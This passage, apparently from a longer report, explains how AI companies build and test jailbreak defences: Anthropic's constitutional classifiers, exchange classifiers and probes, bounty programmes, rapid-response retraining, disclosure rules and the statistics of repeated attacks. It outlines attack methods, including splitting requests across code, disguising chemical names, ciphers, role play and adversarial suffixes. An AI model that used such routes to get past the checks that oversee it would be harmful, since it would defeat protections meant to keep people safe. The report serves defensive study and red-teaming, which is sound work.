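Anthropic's classifiers cover a much narrower subject. Sharma and colleagues built them to keep Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They started with what Anthropic calls a constitution, a list in ordinary English of topics to block and allow. The chemical-weapons version lists producing and dispersing the most tightly controlled chemicals among the blocked topics, and school chemistry, cooking and cleaning products among the allowed ones.

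The company turns these rules into training data in several steps:

1. A language model that Anthropic has not trained to refuse writes requests on every topic in the constitution, and then writes harmful and harmless replies.
2. Another model removes any refusals and other failures that slipped in.
3. Software varies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them or putting them inside known jailbreaks, sometimes in combination.
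4. A model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and writes new attacks of its own.
5. Anthropic adds ordinary harmless text and trains the input and output classifiers on the whole collection.

Anthropic can cover a new danger by editing the rules and generating new data, instead of waiting for people to collect and label examples. Spelling out the allowed topics also matters, because otherwise the classifier might learn to block everything that mentions chemistry.

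The topics that the chemical-weapons classifier learns to allow include phishing scams, ransomware, fake identity documents and homemade guns. Claude's own training has to handle those requests. A suffix that got Claude to write a phishing email would not trigger this classifier, even if the classifier worked perfectly.

### Stopping a reply partway through

Anthropic's output classifier scores the reply after every token. Each score estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, judging by the text so far, and the software stops the reply when a score passes a threshold. During training, Sharma and colleagues minimise this quantity:

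Loss = λ × L(next token) + Σ L(y, p_T)

Here *y* is 1 if the complete reply is harmful and 0 otherwise, and p_T is the classifier's estimate after *T* tokens. L(y, p_T) grows as the estimate moves away from the correct label, and the sum covers every position in the reply. The first term, weighted by λ, also trains the classifier on ordinary next-token prediction so that it does not fit the labels too closely.

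Once the software has stopped a reply, it cannot change its mind, so one high score matters even if later scores would have been low. The training takes this into account by gradually replacing the score at each position with the highest score so far:

p_T = (1 − ω) × s_T + ω × max(s₁, …, s_T)

The raw score after *T* tokens is s_T. The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three quarters of the way through training. If the first three scores were 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the third estimate would be 0.2 (the latest score) at the start of training and 0.7 (the highest so far) at the end. Using the maximum gave better results, but using it from the beginning could make training unstable, because the classifier would learn only from the highest-scoring token.

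When an output classifier stops a reply partway, the user may already have read something harmful. Sharma and colleagues checked for this in 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts. The classifiers blocked 96.7% of the attempts, but in 117 cases (1.17% of all attempts) the output classifier stopped the reply only after it had given harmful information.

### The first bounty programme

Anthropic tested a prototype by paying people to break it. Working with HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, it invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 of those invited took an active part. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions about weapons. It paid out $95,000 in total.

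Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, which is why they claim "over 3,000" hours. They based the estimate on usage logs and adjusted it using participants' reported hours, so it could be too high.

A reply counted as an answer if it scored at least half as many points on a checklist of relevant details as a reply from a model without safety training. By this standard, none of the 113 submitted reports contained answers to all ten questions, and nine contained answers to more than six. When a reply had to be as detailed as the one from the model without safety training, no report contained more than five answers.

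One reported attack seemed to have succeeded completely, until the team found a programming error in the software around the classifier. The classifier had correctly flagged the reply, but the error let up to 128 more tokens through afterward.

The best attacks mostly exploited the scoring. Some participants reworded questions to sound innocent, and others got very long replies that scored points by volume. Participants also used role play, codes and gradual conversations, but the paper lists no adversarial suffixes. That is unsurprising, because nobody outside Anthropic could run GCG on Claude or the classifiers.

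The prototype achieved this by refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. No company could offer the public a chatbot that refuses so often, so the result is weak evidence of what a usable classifier can withstand.

Sharma and colleagues also took a sample of the participants' prompts and measured how often different versions of the system gave a harmful answer:

| System | Attack success rate (%) |
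|---|---|
| Model without safety training | About 16 |
| Model with ordinary safety training | About 14 |
| With safety training and an input classifier | 2 |
| With safety training and both classifiers | 0.5 |

Even the unrestricted model rarely gave a harmful answer, probably because participants had changed their questions so much to get past the classifiers. Most of the improvement came from the input classifier. People wrote these prompts by hand, though, so the proportions could be quite different for suffixes.

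### A version that people could use

To build a more practical system, Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, and listed many more allowed topics. They tested the system with computer-generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons, including 5,681 that used techniques not used to vary the training examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of the jailbreaks without the classifiers and over 95% with them.

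These percentages are not comparable with those in the table above, because the team kept only the jailbreak prompts that got a harmful answer from an unrestricted model.

In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. At that rate, there would be about 3,800 more refusals in a million conversations. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so it affects chemists and chemistry students more than most people.

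The classifiers also increased the computation needed by 23.7%. Sharma and colleagues calculated this from the average lengths of text on Claude's website, about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 tokens of output. The input is so long because it includes everything the model processes, such as documents and earlier messages. The input classifier processes all of this and the output classifier only the reply, so the input classifier handles about 97% of their combined text. Checking only the replies would have taken far less computation, but it would have meant removing the input classifier, which stopped most of the handwritten attacks.

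### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try a demonstration system for a week. Participants had to get through eight levels, each with one forbidden question. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions.

Four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000. According to HackerOne, one team used a universal jailbreak, one used a "borderline-universal" one, and two used several different jailbreaks. Within a week, then, participants had found a single method that got past the classifiers on every question, which nobody had done in the two-month programme.

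"Universal" has a stricter meaning here than in the July 2023 paper. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's summary of the first programme, counts a jailbreak as universal only if it gets detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. By this standard, the single suffix that got GPT-3.5 to answer 47.4% of requests would not have counted as universal.

Willison was disappointed by this standard. He argued that even a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would reveal worrying gaps in the protection.

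Sharma and colleagues' defence of the standard is that a person without expertise needs correct help with nearly every step of making a weapon. They illustrated this with a simple model. Each step succeeds 95% of the time with a detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. Judging by their most successful participant, they assumed that an attacker would get a detailed answer to 60% of questions and a half-detailed answer to the other 40%. The average chance of success per step is then:

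0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

With an unrestricted model, the chance of completing all 50 steps of the process is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. With the classifiers, it is 0.77⁵⁰, or about two in a million. Sharma and colleagues put the reduction at about five orders of magnitude.

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and that nobody can recover from a mistake by asking again. The paper acknowledges these limits and calls the calculation illustrative. Willison's objection is stronger when a single answer is enough to do harm, as with a phishing email. For a project with dozens of difficult steps, it makes sense to worry most about a jailbreak that works every time.

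### Reading the question and the answer together

A year later, Anthropic published a system that needs less computing power, along with weaknesses it had found in the old one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack. In one, the attacker scatters pieces of a forbidden request through harmless material, such as computer code, and has Claude reassemble them. In the other, the attacker gets Claude to answer in disguised language, for example by giving chemicals innocent names. An output classifier that has not read the prompt may be unable to link those names to the chemicals.

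Attacks that split up the request and disguise the answer make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one such attack and to 49% with another. This gap between the attacks worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that a better disguise might reduce accuracy less.

Anthropic's remedy is an exchange classifier, which reads the user's prompt along with the reply as Claude writes it. It can then use the prompt to work out what a harmless-sounding name in the reply stands for.

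Unlike an output-only classifier, an exchange classifier receives the adversarial suffix, so the suffix might in principle mislead it, as Kolter's string misled Llama Guard. Anthropic has not released the classifier's parameters, so an attacker would have to find a suffix by trial and error or hope that one from another model transferred.

The exchange classifier used 50% more computation than the older pair of classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues then reduced the computation in two stages. First, they had a small classifier check every exchange and pass only suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a larger classifier. A false alarm in the first check uses a little extra computation but does not cause a refusal, so the small classifier can flag exchanges more readily.

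Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI has used a similar arrangement. Its first classifier only decides whether content concerns a subject such as biology, and a second classifier, which uses more compute, examines the content that does.

### Using the model's own calculations

The second saving came from replacing the small classifier with a linear probe. A probe is a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude already computes while writing, known as activations. After each token *t*, it calculates:

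p_t = σ(W · ψ_t + b)

Here ψ_t denotes the activations, W and b are the weights and constant set by training, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues use Google's open-weight Gemma models to show how little computation a probe needs. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would take roughly 8 billion, or about 20,000 times as many.

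A probe that judged every token separately would often react to a single odd word. During training, the researchers therefore averaged its raw scores over 16 consecutive tokens. They also had to deal with replies that become harmful only near the end. Suppose a harmful reply and a harmless one begin with the same paragraph. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% for that paragraph, although there is nothing wrong with it. Instead, the researchers weighted each position by its averaged score, z:

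w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z)

If three positions have averaged scores of −4, −4 and 3, their weights are about 0.1%, 0.1% and 99.8%. The probe can then score a reply's harmless opening low with almost no penalty, even if the reply turns harmful later. In a harmless reply, a confident false alarm gets nearly all the weight, so training penalises it heavily.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe did almost as well as the larger classifier, and the two together did better than either alone. They tended to make different mistakes, probably because the classifier uses the text while the probe uses Claude's internal state. But the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often.

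The final system runs the probe on every exchange and sends suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to the larger classifier. For these it combines the two raw scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

### How much better is the new system?

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack four versions, using eight target questions about weapons. They counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model:

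| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Real traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Small and large exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Probe and large exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050 |

The saving in computation is the clearest result. If the older system increased computation by roughly the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues reported, the new one would increase it by less than 1%. This estimate is rough because the older system in this comparison used a different output classifier.

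Most of the drop in refusals came before the probe or the exchange classifier was added. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the older design, as they rebuilt it for this study, refused only 0.073%. The final system also refused slightly more than the two versions before it. Its rate comes from a month-long "shadow" trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In such a trial, the system normally records its decisions without acting on them.

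The evidence for better resistance is weaker because it rests on so few vulnerabilities. The older system had 13 in 695,000 attempts, and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000. If every attempt had the same chance of success against either system, the exchange classifier would still have had two or fewer about a quarter of the time. Anthropic also changed the rewards and the questions between some of the tests, and the systems guarded different versions of Claude.

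Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, but no jailbreak that got all eight answers at half the detail of an unrestricted model. They had found four such jailbreaks for the older system, after an average of 27 hours each, and one for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

Participants in the bounty programme also found no universal jailbreak for the version with small and large classifiers, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found several, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. People made fewer attempts against the final system than against any other version, which may partly explain why they found no universal jailbreak for it.

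### Learning from one example

Somebody will eventually find a jailbreak that gets past any classifier, however well trained. If the company added that jailbreak to a blocklist, the attacker could evade the list by changing a few words. Peng and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, tested whether a classifier could learn to block the whole family of attacks from a single example.

Their method, which they call rapid response, works like this:

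1. The company discovers a successful jailbreak after the fact, for example by reviewing old conversations.
2. A language model summarises the strategy behind it and writes similar attacks for other forbidden requests. The researchers made 1,000 attempts for each strategy.
3. The company retrains its input classifier on the original, the imitations and an equal number of harmless prompts.
4. It adjusts the threshold so that the classifier refuses about as many prompts in the training set as before.

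An exact-string block captures only an attack's wording. The retrained classifier is trained on hundreds of examples in which the wording and the request change but the strategy stays the same, so it can learn to recognise the strategy.

Peng and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, with Llama Guard 2 checking the input. They used six attack strategies, including gradual conversations, requests hidden in programming tasks, and ciphers. For each strategy, they also prepared a variant that they left out of the classifier's training data. For example, the ciphers in the training data shifted letters or replaced them with numbers, while the left-out variant used Morse code.

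The classifier, retrained on one example of each strategy, reduced the success rate of new attacks of the same kind by 99.6% (a factor of more than 240) and that of the unseen variants by 93.6% (a factor of more than 15).

Much of the protection came from the imitations. When the researchers repeated the original example instead of generating imitations of it, attacks of both kinds together succeeded 12% of the time on average. With the full set of imitations, the rate fell to about 1.3%.

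The study also tested regular expressions, which makes it unusually relevant to the blocks of 2023. A language model wrote a text pattern for each example and each imitation, and the filter blocked any prompt that matched a pattern. This was far more thorough than a rule against one published string. The filter reduced attacks of the same kind more than 15-fold after one example, but did considerably worse than the retrained classifier on the unseen variants. Text patterns can therefore cover more than one string if someone writes enough of them, but they work less well than a retrained classifier when the attacker changes the form of the attack.

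The six strategies did not include GCG suffixes, so the 240-fold and 15-fold reductions may not apply to adversarial suffixes. Peng and colleagues took their forbidden requests from AdvBench, the July paper's benchmark, but they mention GCG only as related research.

The result might differ for GCG suffixes because they contain no strategy, such as a fictional scenario or a cipher, that a language model could summarise and use to write new examples. An imitation might look similar but have no effect on a chatbot. The classifier could still learn to recognise that kind of noise, much as a perplexity filter does, and a company could get genuine examples by running the released GCG code. Nobody seems to have published a test of rapid response with suffixes made that way.

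The low refusal rate may also make retraining look slightly better than it is. All the methods increased refusals on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, though retraining increased them least. Peng and colleagues thought this was partly because the retraining used harmless prompts from the same collection.

Rapid response also begins only after a company notices a successful jailbreak, and by then the first attacker already has an answer. Peng and colleagues consider this tolerable when serious harm would take many exchanges, because the company has a chance to intervene before the attacker finishes. They warn that rapid response alone may be inadequate when a single answer could cause great harm.

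## How do companies handle newly published attacks now?

Someone who finds a working adversarial suffix today has more places to report it than in 2023, but the options depend on the model and what the suffix gets it to reveal. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for universal jailbreaks that extract information about biological weapons if the finder signs a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic also accepts reports of jailbreaks that get hacking help from its model Claude Fable 5, but it doesn't pay for them or require a non-disclosure agreement. Most other large developers offer at best an email address or a feedback button. No company seems to have published a deadline for fixing a jailbreak.

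### What the bounties pay for

OpenAI's 2023 bug bounty programme, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws, excluded jailbreaks. SC Media reported at its launch that problems with the content of prompts and responses were "strictly out of scope" and would earn nothing. OpenAI's reason, quoted by TechTarget, was that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". The company still wanted jailbreak reports and provided a separate form for them.

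OpenAI has kept jailbreaks out of its first public programme through several changes to the rules. They were still excluded in November 2025, although by then OpenAI might reward academic research on model safety "in some very limited cases". In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a second public programme, this one for safety problems, and also excluded jailbreaks from it.

Payment for jailbreaks came through separate programmes about weapons. Anthropic began with the bounty on its prototype classifiers, and Anthropic later ran another on an updated version that protected Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI followed with OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), which covered only the ChatGPT agent, and then with OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). Both companies now accept applications all year, and the rewards have grown as the subject has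 narrowed:

| Programme | Subject | Top reward for a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | $15,000 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | The same | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | Ten biological and chemical questions | $25,000 |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Biological threats | $35,000 |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Five biological questions | $25,000 |
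| OpenAI, July 2026 | Biological threats | $50,000 |

Even the highest of these is well below what OpenAI pays for a conventional security flaw. In November 2026, Pogorelec reported that OpenAI's new maximum for exceptional critical findings was $172,000 (*OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, 2026).

A suffix like those published in July 2023 would be unlikely to win the full award in the GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 programmes, where a single prompt had to get an answer to every question from a fresh chat without setting off moderation. In the July paper, the best success rate for a single suffix on GPT-3.5 was 47.4%. If a suffix had that chance on each question independently, it would get answers to every question in a set of five about 2.4% of the time, and in a set of ten about 0.06% of the time. The attacker could try again, but a method that worked on only half the questions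 would earn a smaller, discretionary award at best.

Anthropic has published detailed results from several rounds of testing, including the universal jailbreaks that got past its classifiers. OpenAI (2026) did not report whether anyone had won the earlier prizes when it doubled its reward in July.

Participants in Anthropic's and OpenAI's jailbreak bounty programmes can't freely publish what they find. Under the rules of Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), they may say that the programme exists and that they take part, but they need permission to disclose any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. They accept that a company needs some secrecy while it works on a fix, but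 argue that an indefinite ban mainly protects the company's reputation. OpenAI is less strict in its ordinary security programme, where it aims to authorise publication within 90 days of a report.

Each company decides for itself how serious a submission is. Anthropic pays on a sliding scale, using an internal rubric and its "sole criteria and discretion". Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish their rubrics and allow appeals to an independent expert. They argue that a company that advertises how well its model resists attack has a reason to underrate a successful one.

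### Who may test a chatbot?

Before reporting a jailbreak, a researcher has to get the chatbot to produce something its maker forbids, which usually breaks the terms of service. The company can close the researcher's account and might also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, or under a section of copyright law that forbids bypassing technical protections.

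In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked companies to make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow the company's disclosure rules. Those rules would normally require researchers to report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The second, a technical safe harbour, is to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise these researchers' accounts. Alexander Robey, who had led the SmoothLLM study, was a co-author.

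The second promise addresses the more immediate risk, because a researcher who loses an account may have to abandon other projects. Longpre and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so outsiders cannot check how often this happened or why. They also said enforcement at OpenAI was often lax.

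A malicious user can claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues proposed judging people by their conduct, and they argued that the company should not be the only judge, a role Meta and Anthropic had reserved for themselves. For accounts, they suggested that universities or non-profit organisations could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. A company unwilling to share that decision could offer an independently reviewed appeal after a suspension. Vetting seems better for the most dangerous subjects, because an appeal would come after the chatbot had already answered.

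Companies have adopted parts of this proposal. After reading an early draft of it, OpenAI extended its legal safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Its November 2025 rules still protected research on model issues, though such research usually earned no payment. Anthropic gives accepted bounty participants free access to its latest model and classifiers for authorised testing, which is a limited form of technical safe harbour. Neither company seems to have let an outside body decide who may test its models.

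Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that safe harbours may not clearly cover jailbreaks, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes. That is too pessimistic about OpenAI, whose rules explicitly extend the protection to model issues. It fits Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) better, since Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that all three exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have.

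Barton-Cooper and Gleave both have a personal interest in the subject. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. The two also tried the feedback buttons in Google's chatbot and found no place to describe a method and no promise of a response. Google says it doesn't run a jailbreak programme because fixes need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", which is close to what OpenAI said in 2023. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. One such method, rapid response, did that in tests, though not with GCG suffixes.

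### When one attack works on several chatbots

The same adversarial suffix can work on several companies' models, but reporting it to one company does not warn the others. In 2025, more than 30 researchers proposed that companies give outsiders permission to test models and a way to disclose flaws publicly, according to MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*. Longpre, who led the proposal, described the existing situation as "a little bit of the Wild West". One of the proposal's three recommendations was a standard report form with rules for good-faith use, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI.

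In July 2026, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre introduced a working version of the form in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. Their website, FLARE-AI, turns one submission into a report for every affected developer. It has six required fields and up to 30 optional ones. They estimated that without it, someone reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could spend a day or more filling in forms. But FLARE-AI is still a demonstration, and it delivers reports directly only to the few organisations that have agreed to receive them. Users have to send the report file to any other organisation themselves.

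Anthropic asks people who find an ordinary security flaw in several AI services to report it to each company separately. But under the secrecy terms of its jailbreak bounty, a participant whose suffix also worked on ChatGPT would need permission to warn OpenAI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest exempting such warnings from secrecy agreements. They report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged for its members to share this kind of information, but they want the members to publish how much they use the arrangement.

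The CERT Coordination Center, which has passed reports of software flaws to their makers since 1988, has already handled one such case. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (April 2025) described two handwritten jailbreaks that worked with almost the same wording on different companies' chatbots. One affected eight products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

The Center notified OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral 50 days before publication, Meta 38 days before and X 17 days before. In July 2023, the companies apparently had three or four days. The notice listed Microsoft's Copilot as an affected product but included no date for notifying Microsoft.

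How the companies used the time is much less clear. The notice said that various companies had provided statements and altered their services, but it included a statement from only one of the seven companies, DeepSeek. DeepSeek called the first attack a traditional jailbreak and promised to keep improving its protection, but didn't describe a specific change.

### A reported jailbreak in June 2026

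The most fully documented response to a single report involves Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. The report was about a way of wording requests, not an adversarial suffix. Most of this account comes from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon got past the model's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The US government learned of their report and on 12 June imposed export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

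The company then tested whether the jailbreak gave an attacker anything new. Several less capable models, including some from other developers, identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak was minor. It had deliberately set its classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and it believed the jailbreak had only let through requests within that margin.

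Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and users got the newer model back the next day.

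The 99% figure applies to the technique in Amazon's report, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier handles variations. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often, but gave no figure. Anthropic is the only source for the government testers' verdict that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".

At least one outside expert doubted that there had been a jailbreak to fix. In an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026), Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, said Anthropic had shown her the report. She said the model refused to review some deliberately insecure code for security problems but agreed to fix it, and that further manual steps followed. She considered this the intended behaviour for defensive work. She also said Anthropic was not paying her.

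The case is good evidence that a company can retrain a classifier in under three weeks. But Anthropic had an unusually strong reason to hurry, because a government order had taken the product off the market. Responding to an ordinary report might take much longer.

### What Anthropic promises to fix first

After this dispute, Anthropic began drafting a scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale covers only hacking and runs from 0 to 4. As Anthropic describes it, an assessor scores how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker can find it. Together the scores set a minimum level, which the assessor can raise but not lower.

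If the first score shows that the jailbreak gives the attacker nothing new, the assessor stops and assigns level 0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell at that time would have been severe, but it would score zero now because every security scanner detects the flaw.

A suffix printed in a newspaper would get the highest score for being easy to find, but it would still be rated level 0 if the chatbot's answer contained only what any search engine could supply. OpenAI applies a similar test in its public safety programme, where it does not reward, for example, jailbreaks that return easily searchable information.

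Anthropic has promised to begin deploying preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. The promise includes no deadline for confirming the severity or for a complete fix, and it doesn't cover the forbidden requests in the July paper.

The Frontier Model Forum published its own scale for grading jailbreaks in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reported that this scale too covers hacking and gives most weight to what an attacker gains. The Forum was taking comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the scale before then.

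Anthropic's other commitments vary in how much outsiders can verify:

| Commitment | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Update the classifiers after new jailbreaks | The new Fable 5 classifier, which government researchers tested |
| Watch the main channels for jailbreak reports day and night | Anthropic said in June 2026 that it was creating a team |
| Tell the government about significant jailbreaks | No published case; the government already knew of Amazon's report |
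| Accept reports of hacking jailbreaks in Fable 5 | The programme is open, but Anthropic has published no response times |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who criticise most existing channels, note that anyone can use Anthropic's reporting programme without signing a non-disclosure agreement. People who report a problem may publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. They may also tell other affected companies, but they receive no payment.

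### Accounts and restricted access

A company can also act against users or limit who gets the model. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. It also blocks Fable 5 from helping with some legitimate security testing until it can better confirm who is asking. SC Media reported that Anthropic now keeps business customers' data from both models for 30 days as a safety measure. Stored conversations let a company look for repeated attempts that its classifiers missed, but customers lose some confidentiality.

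OpenAI's public safety programme covers ways of evading account restrictions, suspensions and bans, but not jailbreaks. A ban achieves little if the user can return with a new account, and a faulty check on new accounts, unlike a jailbreak, is a specific bug that an engineer can fix. The announcement does not include the number of accounts banned for jailbreaking.

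## What does patching buy against an attacker who adapts?

Blocking a published string stops attackers who copy it but does almost nothing against those who can find another. Its value therefore depends on how many attackers only copy published strings and how hard it is for the rest to find a new one.

Patching a published string is a very good defense against people who copy it. The patch takes an engineer little work, hardly ever blocks a harmless message, and takes effect for every user of a hosted chatbot at once. Companies can apply it when they most need it, while the press is showing the string to people who could never have made one. It also gives companies time. They had so little notice in July 2023 that their realistic alternative was to leave the strings working.

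A rule that blocks a published string does not change the model. The weakness that let that string override a refusal is still there, and anyone with the released code can search for another string that exploits it. Kolter had other working strings within a week of the paper's publication.

### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 attempts to use an adversarial suffix. In 9,000 the user copies a published string, in 900 the user edits one, and in 100 the user uses a new one. Edited strings work 20% of the time and new ones 50%. These numbers are invented, but the table's 47.4% success rate for copied strings is the rate for the best single suffix on GPT-3.5 in the July paper.

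| Type of attempt | Attempts | Harmful answers without a block | Harmful answers with an exact-string block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied string | 9,000 | 4,266 | 0 |
| Edited string | 900 | 180 | 180 |
| New string | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 10,000 | 4,496 | 230 |

The block stops 9,000 attempts, and another 770 get past it but fail anyway. The remaining 230, or 2.3% of all attempts, produce harmful answers. A single rule has cut the number of harmful answers by 95%, which few other defences could do with so little effort.

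The 20% success rate assumed for edited strings is probably too high, since random edits usually ruin a suffix. If only 1% of the edits worked, 59 attempts would succeed instead of 230.

Other assumptions make the block look more effective than it would be. Some people whose string is blocked will try something else. If one in ten of the copiers edited the string, they would get another 180 answers. New strings can also become popular. If this happened every ten days and the company took two days to block each one, copying would work a fifth of the time and produce about 853 answers. Blocking each string within two hours would reduce that to about 36. A company that relies on blocklists therefore has to keep watching for new strings.

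The totals also count every answer as equally harmful. Most people who paste in a string from a newspaper are probably just curious, while someone who runs a search for a new one may intend harm. If each answer obtained with a new string did 100 times as much harm as any other, the block would reduce the total harm by only 45%.

### What happens when the attacker keeps trying

A defence that stops 95% of new strings sounds strong, but the attacker may need only one success. The formula for edited strings, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, applies here too if the tries are independent. With a probability *p* of 0.05 and *n* = 60 tries:

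1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.954

The attacker has about a 95% chance of getting through at least once, and a better than even chance after 14 tries. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) uses the same formula to show why success rates mean little without the number of attempts. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries, although the attack has not improved.

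A company can make those 60 tries slow or expensive. A rate limit of ten tries a day spreads them over six days. This doesn't change the final probability, but it gives the company six days in which to notice the account. A ban does change the probability. If every failed try carries a chance *b* that the company closes the account, the attacker's chance of succeeding before that happens is:

P = p / (p + (1 − p) × b)

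With a 5% chance of success and a 20% chance of a ban after each failure, P is about 21%. The table compares several rules, still assuming independent tries:

| Rule | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 60 tries without restriction | 95% |
| Ten tries a day for six days | 95% |
| Ban after five failures, one account | 23% |
| Ban after five failures, three accounts | 54% |
| Ban after five failures, twelve accounts | 95% |

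The last row is the same as the first because twelve accounts with five tries each again make 60 tries.

Strict bans also affect ordinary users. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, a person who sends 5,000 messages a year will be flagged about five times. A company that closed accounts after five flags would lose many of its most regular customers, so it would have to count only flags that come close together or have someone review each case.

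### Why the tries are not independent

The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success, but in practice some requests are much less likely to get an answer than others. Suppose the model answers half of the requests 10% of the time and never answers the other half. The average chance per try is still 5%, but after 60 tries at each request the attacker has answers to only about half of them.

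*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) assumes that the chance of success varies smoothly between requests, following a Beta distribution, a curve for probabilities whose shape is set by two parameters, α and β. The average chance is α/(α + β). The simple formula holds if an attacker picks a new request at random for every try, because each try then has that average chance of success. It doesn't hold if the attacker keeps trying the same request. With α = 0.5 and β = 9.5, for example, the average is 5%, but the chance that at least one of 60 tries at a single randomly chosen request succeeds is only about 63%.

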